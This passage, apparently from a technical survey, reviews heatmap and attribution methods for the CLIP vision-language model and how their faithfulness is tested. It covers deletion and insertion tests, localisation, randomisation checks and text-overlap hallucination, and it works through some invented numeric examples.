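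Two related methods also produce heatmaps by comparing parts of the picture with the text. According to Zhao and colleagues, MaskCLIP skips the mixing in the last attention layer and passes each patch's value vector through the later linear steps. The head decomposition of Gandelsman and colleagues adds up every head's contribution from one patch and multiplies the sum by the text embedding. This gives the patch's direct share of the score, before the final scaling to length 1. Unlike the patch-to-text maps, this heatmap includes only what reaches the image embedding.

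### Hiding parts of the picture

The remaining methods remove information and watch what happens. RISE does this without looking inside the model. It covers the picture with many random masks, computes the score each time, and gives each position the average score of the pictures in which it was visible:

$$H_i=\frac{\sum_m M_m(i)\;s(x\odot M_m)}{\sum_m M_m(i)}$$

where $M_m(i)$ is 1 if mask $m$ leaves position $i$ visible and 0 if it hides it. If the boat score tends to be higher whenever the sail is visible, the sail comes out bright. Each position's average also depends on whatever else the masks happened to show, so RISE needs many runs to separate the sail's effect from chance. CLIP's scores make this harder because they vary over such a narrow range.

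M2IB compresses features inside the model instead of covering pixels. According to Zhao and colleagues, it applies the information bottleneck principle by searching for a representation that discards as much of the input as possible while keeping what matters for the match. Regions whose information is kept get high values in the heatmap. Each picture-text pair requires solving a small optimisation problem, and Zhao and colleagues criticise the number of settings users must choose.

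Any method that covers pixels has to replace them with something, such as a black square, and the score may change because of the square itself. Cluster-based Concept Importance, the method introduced in *Concept Regions Matter*, avoids this by hiding patches from the model's attention. It first uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the patches into groups with similar vectors, for instance seven groups. For the lake photograph, these might include the sail, the hull, the water and the sky. It then takes one group at a time and sets the attention score of every patch in the group to minus infinity in every layer and head. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so no token receives information from those patches.

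The class token then produces a new image embedding and a new score $s_k$. The drop in score, as a share of all the drops, is the value for the whole group:

$$\Delta s_k=s-s_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j\Delta s_j}$$

The method blocks the patches in every layer because blocking them only in the last would let information about the sail spread to other patches first. Blocking from the start has the same effect on the remaining tokens as deleting those patches from the sequence. The drop in the model's score therefore measures the effect of removing the patches, without a linear approximation or any assumption about what attention means.

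The maps still need careful reading. All patches in a group get the same value, so a sharp outline around the boat comes from the clustering and doesn't show that every part of the boat mattered. If the sail and the hull fall into different groups and either is enough to recognise a boat, hiding one will barely lower the score, and both may look unimportant. Dividing by the total can also distort the result. For example, drops of 0.06, 0.02 and −0.03 add up to 0.05 and become weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6. If the drops nearly cancelled, small differences would become very large weights, so reporting the drops themselves is safer. Finally, hiding the sky might remove patches that the model would have used for storage, and the drop would then be a poor measure of how much the sky itself mattered.

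### What each method reads and costs

Zhao and colleagues timed most of these methods on the same graphics card. LeGrad's time comes from Bousselham and colleagues, who used a different setup and measured GAME at 21 pictures per second, about half the speed that Zhao and colleagues report. Only large differences between the two papers' timings are therefore meaningful. CLIP Surgery takes 2.9 seconds, which is surprisingly long for a method without gradients, possibly because it encodes many prompts for its list of classes.

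| Method | What it reads | Depends on the text? | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Class token's attention in the last layer | No | 12 ms |
| Attention rollout | Attention in all layers | No | 30 ms |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients in one layer | Yes | 11 ms |
| gScoreCAM | Activations, gradients, and scores of masked pictures | Yes | About 300 extra runs of the image encoder |
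| GAME | Attention and its gradients in all layers | Yes | 23 ms |
| LeGrad | Gradients of attention in all layers | Yes | About 10 ms |
| Grad-ECLIP | Values, queries, keys and gradients in the last layer | Yes | 17 ms |
| Patch-to-text map | Final patch vectors | Yes | One run |
| MaskCLIP | Value vectors in the last layer | Yes | 12 ms |
| CLIP Surgery | Patch vectors from a modified second path | Yes, and on the list of classes | 2.9 s |
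| M2IB | Compressed image and text features | Yes | 0.58 s |
| RISE | Scores of randomly masked pictures | Yes | 6.2 s |
| Cluster-based Concept Importance | Patch vectors, and scores with groups of patches blocked | Yes | One run, plus one for each group |

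## Do heatmaps show what the model used?

The heatmap methods GAME, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP can each mark a different part of the same photograph as the most important for the same text. You can't tell which map to trust just by looking, because a map that looks sensible may not show what CLIP used. Researchers therefore edit the picture and check whether CLIP's output changes as you would expect from the heatmap.

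### Deletion and insertion, step by step

*Concept Regions Matter* describes a typical deletion test. The test enlarges the 14 × 14 heatmap to 224 × 224 and ranks the pixels from most to least important. It replaces the top 0.5% with random noise and checks whether CLIP still picks the right class. It then does the same with the next 0.5%, continuing for 100 steps, until about half the picture is noise. Each step replaces about 250 pixels, roughly the area of one patch. Running the test on many pictures gives an accuracy for each step, and the average of these accuracies is called the area under the curve. If the heatmap puts the pixels that matter first, accuracy drops early and the area is small.

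The insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals the pixels in the same order. With a good map, accuracy rises early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Suppose CLIP classifies 70% of a set of lake photographs correctly, and each photograph consists of a sail, a hull, water and sky of equal size. One heatmap method ranks them in that order, and another ranks them water, sky, hull, sail. With invented accuracies, the tests might go like this:

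| Regions removed or revealed | Deletion, sail first | Deletion, water first | Insertion, sail first | Insertion, water first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Area | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The sail-first map does better on both tests. Zhao and colleagues combine the two results by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.49 for the sail-first map and −0.13 for the other.

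A method can have a negative difference without being worse than chance, because the real test stops halfway. Deletion pictures keep at least half their pixels, while insertion pictures show at most half, so even a random order would probably score higher on deletion than on insertion. The published CLIP comparisons don't include a random order, so it's hard to say how much better than chance the weaker methods are.

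### The results for CLIP

*Concept Regions Matter* ran both tests on CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet validation images, using each image's true label as the text. Its numbers for the older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues. Ranks are in brackets.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-based Concept Importance | 0.181 (1) | 0.418 (1) |
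| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 (2) | 0.384 (2) |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 (3) | 0.334 (6) |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 (4) | 0.383 (3) |
| GAME | 0.336 (5) | 0.361 (4) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 (6) | 0.268 (8) |
| M2IB | 0.363 (7) | 0.335 (5) |
| Raw attention | 0.383 (8) | 0.249 (9) |
| Attention rollout | 0.408 (9) | 0.280 (7) |

The top two places are the same in both tests, but the middle of the table changes. MaskCLIP drops from third to sixth. CLIP Surgery is well behind Grad-ECLIP on deletion but nearly level with it on insertion, where it moves ahead (0.602 against 0.599) if a picture counts as correct whenever the true class is among CLIP's top five. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP Surgery's maps, which give nearly the same high value to the whole object. The maps therefore reveal the right area early in the insertion test, but they don't show which part of the object to delete first.

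The ranking of heatmap methods also depends on the task. On COCO, where the test measures how often CLIP matches a picture with its caption, Cluster-based Concept Importance still ranks first. But MaskCLIP does slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on deletion when the task is to find the right caption for a picture (0.152 against 0.155, where lower is better), and GAME does slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on insertion. CLIP Surgery does worse than raw attention on deletion.

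Each map also explains the score for one text, whereas the test measures accuracy, which depends on the margins between that score and the scores for 999 other texts. A correct map can therefore do badly on the test if the evidence it highlights, such as the water, supports several classes equally. A fairer test of these maps would track the score itself, and accuracy would suit maps that explain the margins.

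### Finding the object is a different test

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with a human outline of the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the object. The energy version measures what share of the map's total brightness falls on the object. Other tests treat the heatmap as a cutout of the object and measure how much it overlaps with the human outline.

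On 12,419 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, Zhao and colleagues found that the brightest point in Grad-ECLIP's heatmaps fell on the object 89% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP Surgery, 47% for GAME, 40% for MaskCLIP and 18% for Grad-CAM. CLIP Surgery's heatmaps overlapped more with the outlined object (0.35 against 0.29 for Grad-ECLIP), as expected, because they fill the whole object. These rankings don't match the deletion results. GAME beats MaskCLIP at pointing, and M2IB (26%) beats Grad-CAM, but both lose those comparisons on deletion. Zhao and colleagues warn that accurately locating the object doesn't necessarily make a heatmap faithful to what the model used.

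If CLIP recognised boats by the water, a heatmap method that always highlighted the boat would still score 100% in the pointing game. Grad-ECLIP's good results on both kinds of test are consistent with CLIP mostly using the object, but they are averages over thousands of pictures and are only weak evidence about any single one.

Some localisation tests are also too easy. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight ordinary image classifiers. When the researchers drew a rectangle around each object, a random point landed inside it about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three models, yet only 51% to 60% of its brightness fell inside the object's exact outline. An even spread would have put 18% there. Zhao and colleagues used outlines, so their pointing results for CLIP don't have this particular weakness.

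Heatmaps can be hard to judge by eye. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared heatmaps for a vision transformer trained to detect tumours in breast MRI scans. In a malignant case, all the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the tumour, but their deletion scores differed considerably. In a scan without a tumour, the two methods with the best scores produced noticeably different maps.

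Heatmaps can also be tested with users instead of masking. Zhao and colleagues showed 34 people a picture with two captions and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. People were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. Predicting CLIP's choice is a better task than rating how nice a map looks, but everyone answered the questions without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

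### What does the masking itself do?

The most common objection to deletion tests is that CLIP was never trained on photographs half covered in noise. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of the deleted evidence or the unfamiliar noise. The shape of the deleted region may also be evidence of the object, as when a compact hole has the outline of a boat.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the filler matters. They ran the same deletion test with black patches, white patches, patches of the scan's minimum brightness, and attention masking, which blocks the patches inside the transformer and needs no filler. Lower is better:

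| Order of deletion | Black | White | Minimum brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method looks about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. Black patches seem to damage the prediction wherever they are placed. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filler. The top-ranked method does change, but the top two are always within each other's margin of error. It is more convincing that the methods lose their advantage over a random order when the patches are black. This result comes from one model with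 57% accuracy on a hard task, but it is a good reason to repeat the CLIP comparisons with something other than random noise.

Researchers have answered this objection in several ways. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fillers. *H-Sets* (2026) prefers ROAD, a test that fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to keep the picture closer to a natural one. ROAR, an older test, retrains the model on the masked pictures. *H-Sets* rejects it because retraining takes too much computation. Retraining CLIP would take even more, and it would produce a different model from the one being explained.

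A remedy that needs less computation is to compare two orders of deletion. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the patches once from most to least important and once from least to most, then subtracts one area under the curve from the other. Both runs use the same filler, so the subtraction should largely cancel damage that occurs wherever the filler goes, but it won't cancel damage that depends on the shape of the removed region.

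### A masking method in a masking test

Cluster-based Concept Importance, the winner in the table, hides groups of patches and measures how far the score falls. The deletion test works in a similar way, hiding pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls, so it may favor this method.

The method isn't identical to the test, since it blocks patches from attention and looks at one score, while the test paints noise over pixels and looks at the choice among 1,000 classes. And if the user wants to know what would happen without the water, it's reasonable to measure exactly that. But the result then can't show that the method is faithful in any wider sense. The method is also the only one in the table that hides regions and rescores the picture, because Zhao and colleagues left RISE out of their numerical tests due to the computation it requires. So it's unclear how much of the lead comes from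 the clustering and how much from the masking. Switching the test to attention masking is the best answer to the filler problem, but it would make this problem worse, because the method and the test would then perform the same operation.

Search-based methods optimise the test score directly. The basic version, greedy search, divides the picture into regions and finds the one that gives the class the highest score when everything else is hidden. It then keeps adding the best remaining region. With 64 regions, this takes about 4,100 runs of the model per picture. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that gives the search a better starting set. TRACE draws 32 random sets of eight regions, scores them, and makes the regions in the best sets more likely to be drawn again. After five rounds of this, the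 greedy search starts from the best set found.

On pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies correctly, TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868. (These areas average the model's normalised class score, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above.) On a subset of 100 pictures, insertion improved from 0.839 to 0.872, but deletion got slightly worse, rising from 0.108 to 0.120. With CLIP's RN101 model, a related method called CoPAIR improved insertion from 0.668 to 0.704 but raised deletion from 0.046 to 0.075. This makes sense because both methods evaluate a set of regions only by the class score when those regions are visible, not when they are missing.

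These are the best insertion results so far for CLIP, well ahead of older methods such as RISE (0.450) and plain gradients (0.339) on RN101. But Gu and colleagues' other experiments suggest caution about treating the top-scoring map as the only explanation. Searches that started from sets of four and of eight regions had nearly equal insertion areas (0.868 and 0.872), yet the top four regions of the larger set overlapped with the smaller set by only 43%. Greedy search from a random starting set scored only about 0.01 lower than ordinary greedy search. Apparently many different orders score almost equally well. A search through thousands of masked pictures may also find combinations that score well on the insertion test because of CLIP's odd reactions to masking.

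### Is attention an explanation?

The slogan "attention is not explanation" comes from research on language models, where critics showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Defenders replied that the weights a model actually computed can still be informative.

For CLIP, the deletion results support the critics. Raw attention and rollout have the worst deletion areas in the table, and *What Helps—and What Hurts* likewise found that rollout scored lower than gradient-based methods on an ordinary vision transformer (0.27 against 0.37 and 0.38 on its two-order test). The result is even clearer for text. Zhao and colleagues revealed a caption's words one at a time in order of importance and measured how often CLIP found the matching picture. The average was 12.9% when Grad-ECLIP ranked the words and 0.7% when raw attention did. This fits Lee and Choi's measurements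 of the end-of-text token's attention.

Attention's poor scores on images may be partly unfair, though, because only the other methods in the table are given a class to explain. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over all the classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while last-layer attention scored 0.407. So attention can be a decent guide to what matters for the model's output in general. They don't claim that averaging is the best way to remove class information, and it may have hurt Grad-CAM's score more than necessary.

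Zhao and colleagues also ran Grad-ECLIP without its loosened attention weights, leaving the value vectors and gradients. The deletion area rose only from 0.246 to 0.254, so Grad-ECLIP's performance comes mostly from those two components.

### Randomising the model

A heatmap that explains a model should change when the model's weights are randomized. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of this that needs no masking, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) shows how it works for a vision transformer. The tester replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, redraws the heatmap, and computes its rank correlation with the original, then repeats this one layer down at a time until the whole network is random. If the map still looks the same at the end, it came from the picture (perhaps from its edges) and not from anything the model learned. A second check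 trains a model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

In the original experiments, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation, which had been popular for its crisp outlines, failed. For CLIP, one could randomise each encoder separately. Raw attention and rollout would certainly fail if the text encoder were randomised, because neither uses the text.

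Passing the randomisation check proves little about a heatmap's quality. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls it "the bare minimum requirement" for an explanation method. Grad-CAM passed it on the models of 2018 but still does badly in deletion and insertion tests on CLIP. How much a map changes when the model is randomised isn't a good measure of quality either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a method can score well just by adding noise to its maps, because noise lowers the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. It also shows that randomising the top layers leaves some of the network's activation patterns nearly intact, so a faithful map should still somewhat resemble the original. The check is therefore good for catching maps that ignore the model, but not for choosing between maps that depend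 on it.

### When the criteria disagree

Deletion and insertion sometimes rank methods differently, and that isn't just noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study three accepted criteria and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the full input and $R$ the parts that an explanation selects:

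$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(\text{only }R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(\text{all but }R)$$

A good heatmap has low sufficiency, meaning the selected parts alone nearly preserve the score, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls when those parts are removed. Insertion and deletion apply the same two ideas step by step.

Suppose a model gives "boat" a probability of 0.90 for a whole picture, 0.60 for the sail alone and 0.30 for the water alone. Removing the sail lowers the probability only to 0.85, because the hull is still enough to recognise a boat. Removing the water lowers it to 0.65.

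| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "It was the sail" | **0.30** | 0.05 |
| "It was the water" | 0.60 | **0.25** |

Both criteria are correct, because the sail is the strongest evidence on its own, while removing the water lowers the model's score the most.

The third criterion, infidelity, checks the size of the attributions $\phi$ as well as their order. It changes the input by various amounts $I$ and compares the predicted change in the score with the real one:

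$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Multiplying a heatmap by ten doesn't change the areas under its deletion and insertion curves but can make its infidelity score much worse. Most CLIP heatmaps can't be tested fairly for infidelity in their published form, because rescaling them to a range of 0 to 1 discards the original magnitudes of their values.

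Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle these choices, which have to depend on the purpose of the explanation. That seems right for CLIP. Someone who wants to crop a picture without changing its search results needs sufficiency, while someone checking whether CLIP depends on a watermark needs comprehensiveness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that each method also builds in assumptions, such as what counts as a missing feature, so heatmaps differ partly because the methods measure different things. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

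Some criteria barely distinguish between methods. Faithfulness Correlation changes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches their attributions. *HiLRP* (2026) found that this criterion couldn't separate good methods from bad ones on modern vision transformers, and attributes this to how little these models react when a region disappears. Nishankar and colleagues got a similar result, but they changed only 224 values at a time in a picture of more than 50,000 pixels. Such small changes would be expected to produce a weak signal, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that setting.

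Checking the size of each part's contribution is difficult but possible. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a classifier whose score is an exact sum of contributions from parts of the object. On 200 test pictures, the contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the real effect of removing each part, while no competing method got above 0.34. The model was designed for this, so the result doesn't carry over to CLIP. It does suggest that CLIP heatmaps could usefully be tested by predicting how far the score should fall without a region, then removing the region and measuring the drop.

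Even with a well-chosen criterion, a ranking of heatmap methods applies only to the model it was tested on. Nishankar and colleagues used the pointing game to rank their methods separately on each of the eight classifiers, and the average correlation between the rankings was just 0.35. Most of the CLIP results above come from ViT-B/16, so the order could well be different for SigLIP 2, which has no class token.

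## Does a heatmap respond to the words?

A heatmap for the text "sheep" can light up one of the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) show this in *Disentangling Hallucinations* for several methods, including Grad-CAM, LeGrad and GAME, and call it hallucination. In their photograph of a giraffe and a zebra, maps for "bird" also have bright areas. Deletion and insertion tests usually don't detect this problem because they use maps computed for the picture's correct label.

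### A copy of the dog's map

Bilgiç and colleagues trace the problem to overlap between text embeddings. They compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one another, which makes 499,500 pairs. The average cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10, so no two names were at right angles. (The highest was 1.00, probably because ImageNet uses a few names twice, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine.)

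Suppose "sheep" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.6. Then

$$t_{\text{sheep}}=0.6\,t_{\text{dog}}+0.8\,u$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $t_{\text{dog}}$. Suppose also that the heatmap method is linear in the text, so that the map $H$ for a weighted sum of two texts is the same weighted sum of their maps. It follows that

$$H(t_{\text{sheep}})=0.6\,H(t_{\text{dog}})+0.8\,H(u)$$

and the sheep map contains a copy of the dog map at 60% strength. Here is an invented example for a dog on grass, in which each map adds up to the score:

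| Region | Map for "dog" | Copy in the "sheep" map | Remaining term | Map for "sheep" | Map for "sheep", rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Coat | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | |

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove that the sheep map will mislead anyone. The remaining term can cancel the copy, as it partly does on the head, or add to it, as it does on the coat. Bilgiç and colleagues count a map as hallucinated only if its average is at least as high as the average for the object that is present. A copy at 60% strength can't reach that level unless the remaining term adds to it. In the example, the sheep map averages 0.06 and the dog map 0.10.

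Much of the visual effect comes from rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. The coat is then as red in the sheep map as the head is in the dog map, although its value before rescaling is a third lower. Drawing both maps on one colour scale, with the scores printed beside them, would remove much of the confusion.

Most of these methods also aren't strictly linear, because Grad-CAM, LeGrad and GAME all set negative values to zero, and GAME multiplies its layers together. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge the nonlinear steps in GAME, though their formulas for Grad-CAM and LeGrad don't show negative values being set to zero. They argue that a nonlinear method is still roughly linear for small changes to the text. But replacing $t_{\text{sheep}}$ with $u$ moves a vector of length 1 by 0.63, which isn't a small change.

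Bilgiç and colleagues found that maps for absent objects get stronger as the cosine between the two names rises, but the relationship is weak. The correlation was 0.18 for GAME, 0.22 for LeGrad and 0.35 for Grad-CAM. Even for Grad-CAM, the cosine accounts for only about 12% of the variation, which suggests that overlap isn't the main cause.

The average of 0.59 also says little about dogs and sheep in particular. For $N$ embeddings of length 1, the squared length of their average is

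$$\lVert\bar t\rVert^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}t_i\cdot t_j\approx 0.59$$

which is almost exactly the mean cosine. If we subtract the average class name from every class name, the mean overlap falls to practically zero. So for a typical pair, the overlap comes from a direction that all class names share, and only the excess above 0.59 reflects a closer relation between the two. This would help explain why "bird" lights up parts of a picture of a giraffe and a zebra. It also fits the finding of Li and colleagues that an empty text produces much the same bright spots as a class name.

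The sheep map may not be wrong. In the example, "sheep" scores 0.18 although the picture contains no sheep, so the score must come from the dog or the grass. A map that highlights the dog's coat can therefore be a faithful explanation of the low score, but it misleads people who read it as showing where a sheep is.

### Removing the overlap from the text

As a remedy, Bilgiç and colleagues propose orthogonal semantic projection, which changes the text embedding before any heatmap method uses it. The user lists distractors, which are other concepts the heatmap might highlight. The algorithm finds the distractor that overlaps most with the text embedding and subtracts the shared part. It repeats this with what is left until the remainder is at right angles to every distractor chosen. It then scales the remainder to length 1 and uses it in place of the text embedding. With "dog" as the only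 distractor for "sheep", the remainder is $u$.

For their main experiments, Bilgiç and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write 40 distractors for each ImageNet class. Fifteen name things that look similar to the class, 15 name things that often appear in the same photographs, and 10 are broader or narrower terms. They then tested two maps for each of 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, one for the right class and one for a randomly chosen absent class.

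Their main measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random object pixel in the right class's map is brighter than a random pixel from the rest of that map or from anywhere in the absent class's map. Guessing would give 50%. With Grad-CAM on CLIP, projection raised AUROC from 65.4% to 71.8%. The gains were smaller for GAME (77.6% to 80.1%) and LeGrad (79.6% to 80.6%).

These gains in AUROC seem to come mainly from better maps of objects that are present, rather than weaker maps for absent ones. For Grad-CAM on CLIP, the overlap between the map and the outlined object rose from 44.7% to 51.4% for the right class, but only from 33.8% to 34.2% for the absent class. Averaged over all nine combinations of method and model, the absent-class overlap hardly changed (40.1% to 40.3%). Bilgiç and colleagues tuned their settings on 20 pictures to widen the gap between present and absent classes,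 and they say that other settings suppress the absent ones more strongly.

The dog example suggests why suppression is hard. Projection removes the copy but leaves $H(u)$, which is −0.05 on the head, 0.05 on the coat and 0 on the grass. Setting negative values to zero and rescaling as usual then makes the coat bright red again.

The choice of distractors matters too. When Bilgiç and colleagues used the other ImageNet class names instead of Gemini's lists, LeGrad's AUROC on CLIP fell from 79.6% to 77.5%. The list doesn't need to be long, since in a separate test of LeGrad with Gemini's distractors, the gain was largest with five.

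A projected map explains the score of an altered text, so it could be less faithful to CLIP's real score. Bilgiç and colleagues checked this with deletion and insertion tests that used CLIP's original text embeddings. With projection, the difference between the insertion and deletion areas rose from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM and from 5.22 to 5.68 for GAME, and stayed at about 6.6 for LeGrad. By this measure, projection didn't make the maps less faithful, at least for objects that are present.

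They also ran a study with 200 people from 21 countries. Each person saw heatmaps over photographs containing at least two kinds of object and chose which one the model was focusing on, or "none of them". With projection, people identified the right answer more often, were more confident, and rated the maps as more helpful. But for this study the list of distractors contained only the two objects in the picture and one absent object. Someone had therefore already chosen the objects to separate, which a user with an unfamiliar picture might not be able to do. The study also measured whether people could guess the text from the map, which is a reasonable test of whether a map responds to the words, but not of whether CLIP used the highlighted region.

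### A map of the margin

Explaining a margin is another way to remove what two texts have in common. For a linear method, the map of the margin is the difference between the two maps:

$$H(t_{\text{sheep}}-t_{\text{dog}})=H(t_{\text{sheep}})-H(t_{\text{dog}})$$

In the example, this gives −0.10 for the head, 0 for the coat and −0.02 for the grass. The head is the main reason "dog" beats "sheep". The coat, which dominated the sheep map, supports both texts equally.

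Projection subtracts only 0.6 of the dog embedding, whereas the margin subtracts all of it. The margin is easier to interpret because it determines which text scores higher, while no sentence in the comparison has the embedding $u$. The component that all class names share also cancels exactly in the margin. CLIP Surgery does something similar by subtracting the average class.

To make a margin map, the user has to choose a rival prompt, and the result depends on that choice. The map also needs a second colour for negative values, which most CLIP heatmaps discard. With gradient methods, the user has to differentiate the margin rather than subtract two finished heatmaps, because those have already lost their negative values and their scale.

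### Which word matched which region?

Even a map that responds correctly to the text as a whole may not show how CLIP matched a caption. Suppose a photograph contains a boat and a jetty, and the caption is "a boat beside a jetty". A good heatmap highlights both objects. The same heatmap would result if CLIP had matched the word "boat" with the jetty and the word "jetty" with the boat:

| Region | Correct match: "boat" | Correct match: "jetty" | Crossed match: "boat" | Crossed match: "jetty" | Total in either case |
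|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Jetty | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

In these invented numbers, the two cases have the same total for each region and the same total for each word. A heatmap over the picture and a row of numbers over the caption show only these totals. To tell the cases apart, a method has to estimate the cell for each pair of a word and a region.

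Moeller and colleagues do this with a method that later work calls exCLIP. They start from four scores, using a black image $r_a$ and a caption of meaningless padding tokens $r_b$ as empty versions of the picture $a$ and the caption $b$:

$$s(a,b)-s(r_a,b)-s(a,r_b)+s(r_a,r_b)$$

This is the part of the score that requires both the picture and the caption. If the four scores are 0.28, 0.17, 0.16 and 0.15, that part is $0.28-0.17-0.16+0.15=0.10$.

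Because CLIP's encoders don't interact until the end, this quantity splits into one term for each pair of an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$:

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the average rate at which feature $i$ changes dimension $k$ of the image embedding along a straight path from a black image to the real one. $J^b_{kj}$ is the same quantity for the text. Moeller and colleagues take 50 steps along each path, then sum over the features within each patch and token to get one number for each patch-token pair. They apply the calculation to a late layer, where each patch's features already include information from other patches, rather than to the pixels.

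Moeller and colleagues treat the total as an approximation of the score, which is accurate only if the three scores with an empty input are close to zero. In the example they aren't, and the pairs account for only 0.10 of the 0.28 score. The pairs are still useful, but they cover only what the picture and caption contribute jointly, which may be much less than the whole score.

### Does CLIP penalise the wrong object?

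Moeller and colleagues used these pairs to test whether the attributions respond to individual words. They chose COCO photographs that show two different objects, both named in the caption. The attribution between a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch between word and object therefore often lowers CLIP's similarity score instead of having no effect on it.

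They also changed one object in a caption to a plausible wrong one. In 100 hand-made COCO examples, the similarity score fell 95.2% of the time, and so did the attribution between the changed word and the original object. In a larger set of automatically written captions, the score fell in 89.1% of pairs but the attribution in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of those pairs, the score fell but the attribution for that region didn't. This is a good test because the changed captions are ordinary sentences, unlike images with half their pixels missing.

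The attributions locate objects much better for some words than for others. In an OpenCLIP model, 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box on average, compared with 7% for "snowboard". Further ordinary contrastive training on COCO improved localization for most classes. Moeller and colleagues examined the worst failures in three models and found that about half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. They see this as a weakness of CLIP, which seems likely because training rarely forces the model to distinguish a bat from a baseball field. If so, these maps are faithful to the model even though they miss the object.

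### Treating patches and words as players

FIXLIP, the method in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimates the pairs by masking. It borrows from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's result among its members. The players are the patches and the words, and the result $\nu(M)$ is the similarity score when only the players in the set $M$ are visible. FIXLIP approximates this by

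$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

where $e_0$ is the score with everything hidden, $e_i$ is what player $i$ adds alone, and $e_{ij}$ is what two players add or remove when they appear together.

With only two players, a sail patch and the word "boat", four scores are enough to calculate every effect. Suppose the score is 0.15 with both hidden, 0.16 with only the sail visible, 0.17 with only the word, and 0.28 with both. Then $e_0=0.15$, the sail adds 0.01, the word adds 0.02, and the pair adds a further $0.28-0.16-0.17+0.15=0.10$. exCLIP starts from the same calculation.

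With more players, there are too many combinations to try, so FIXLIP hides random sets of patches and words, records the scores, and finds the values of $e$ that best fit them by least squares. Each player stays visible with probability $p$. At $p=0.5$ every combination counts equally, while $p=0.7$ favours inputs with less hidden, which are more like CLIP's training data. FIXLIP hides a patch by setting its pixels to zero after the usual colour normalisation. It hides a word by blocking attention to the word's tokens, leaving the start and end tokens in place.

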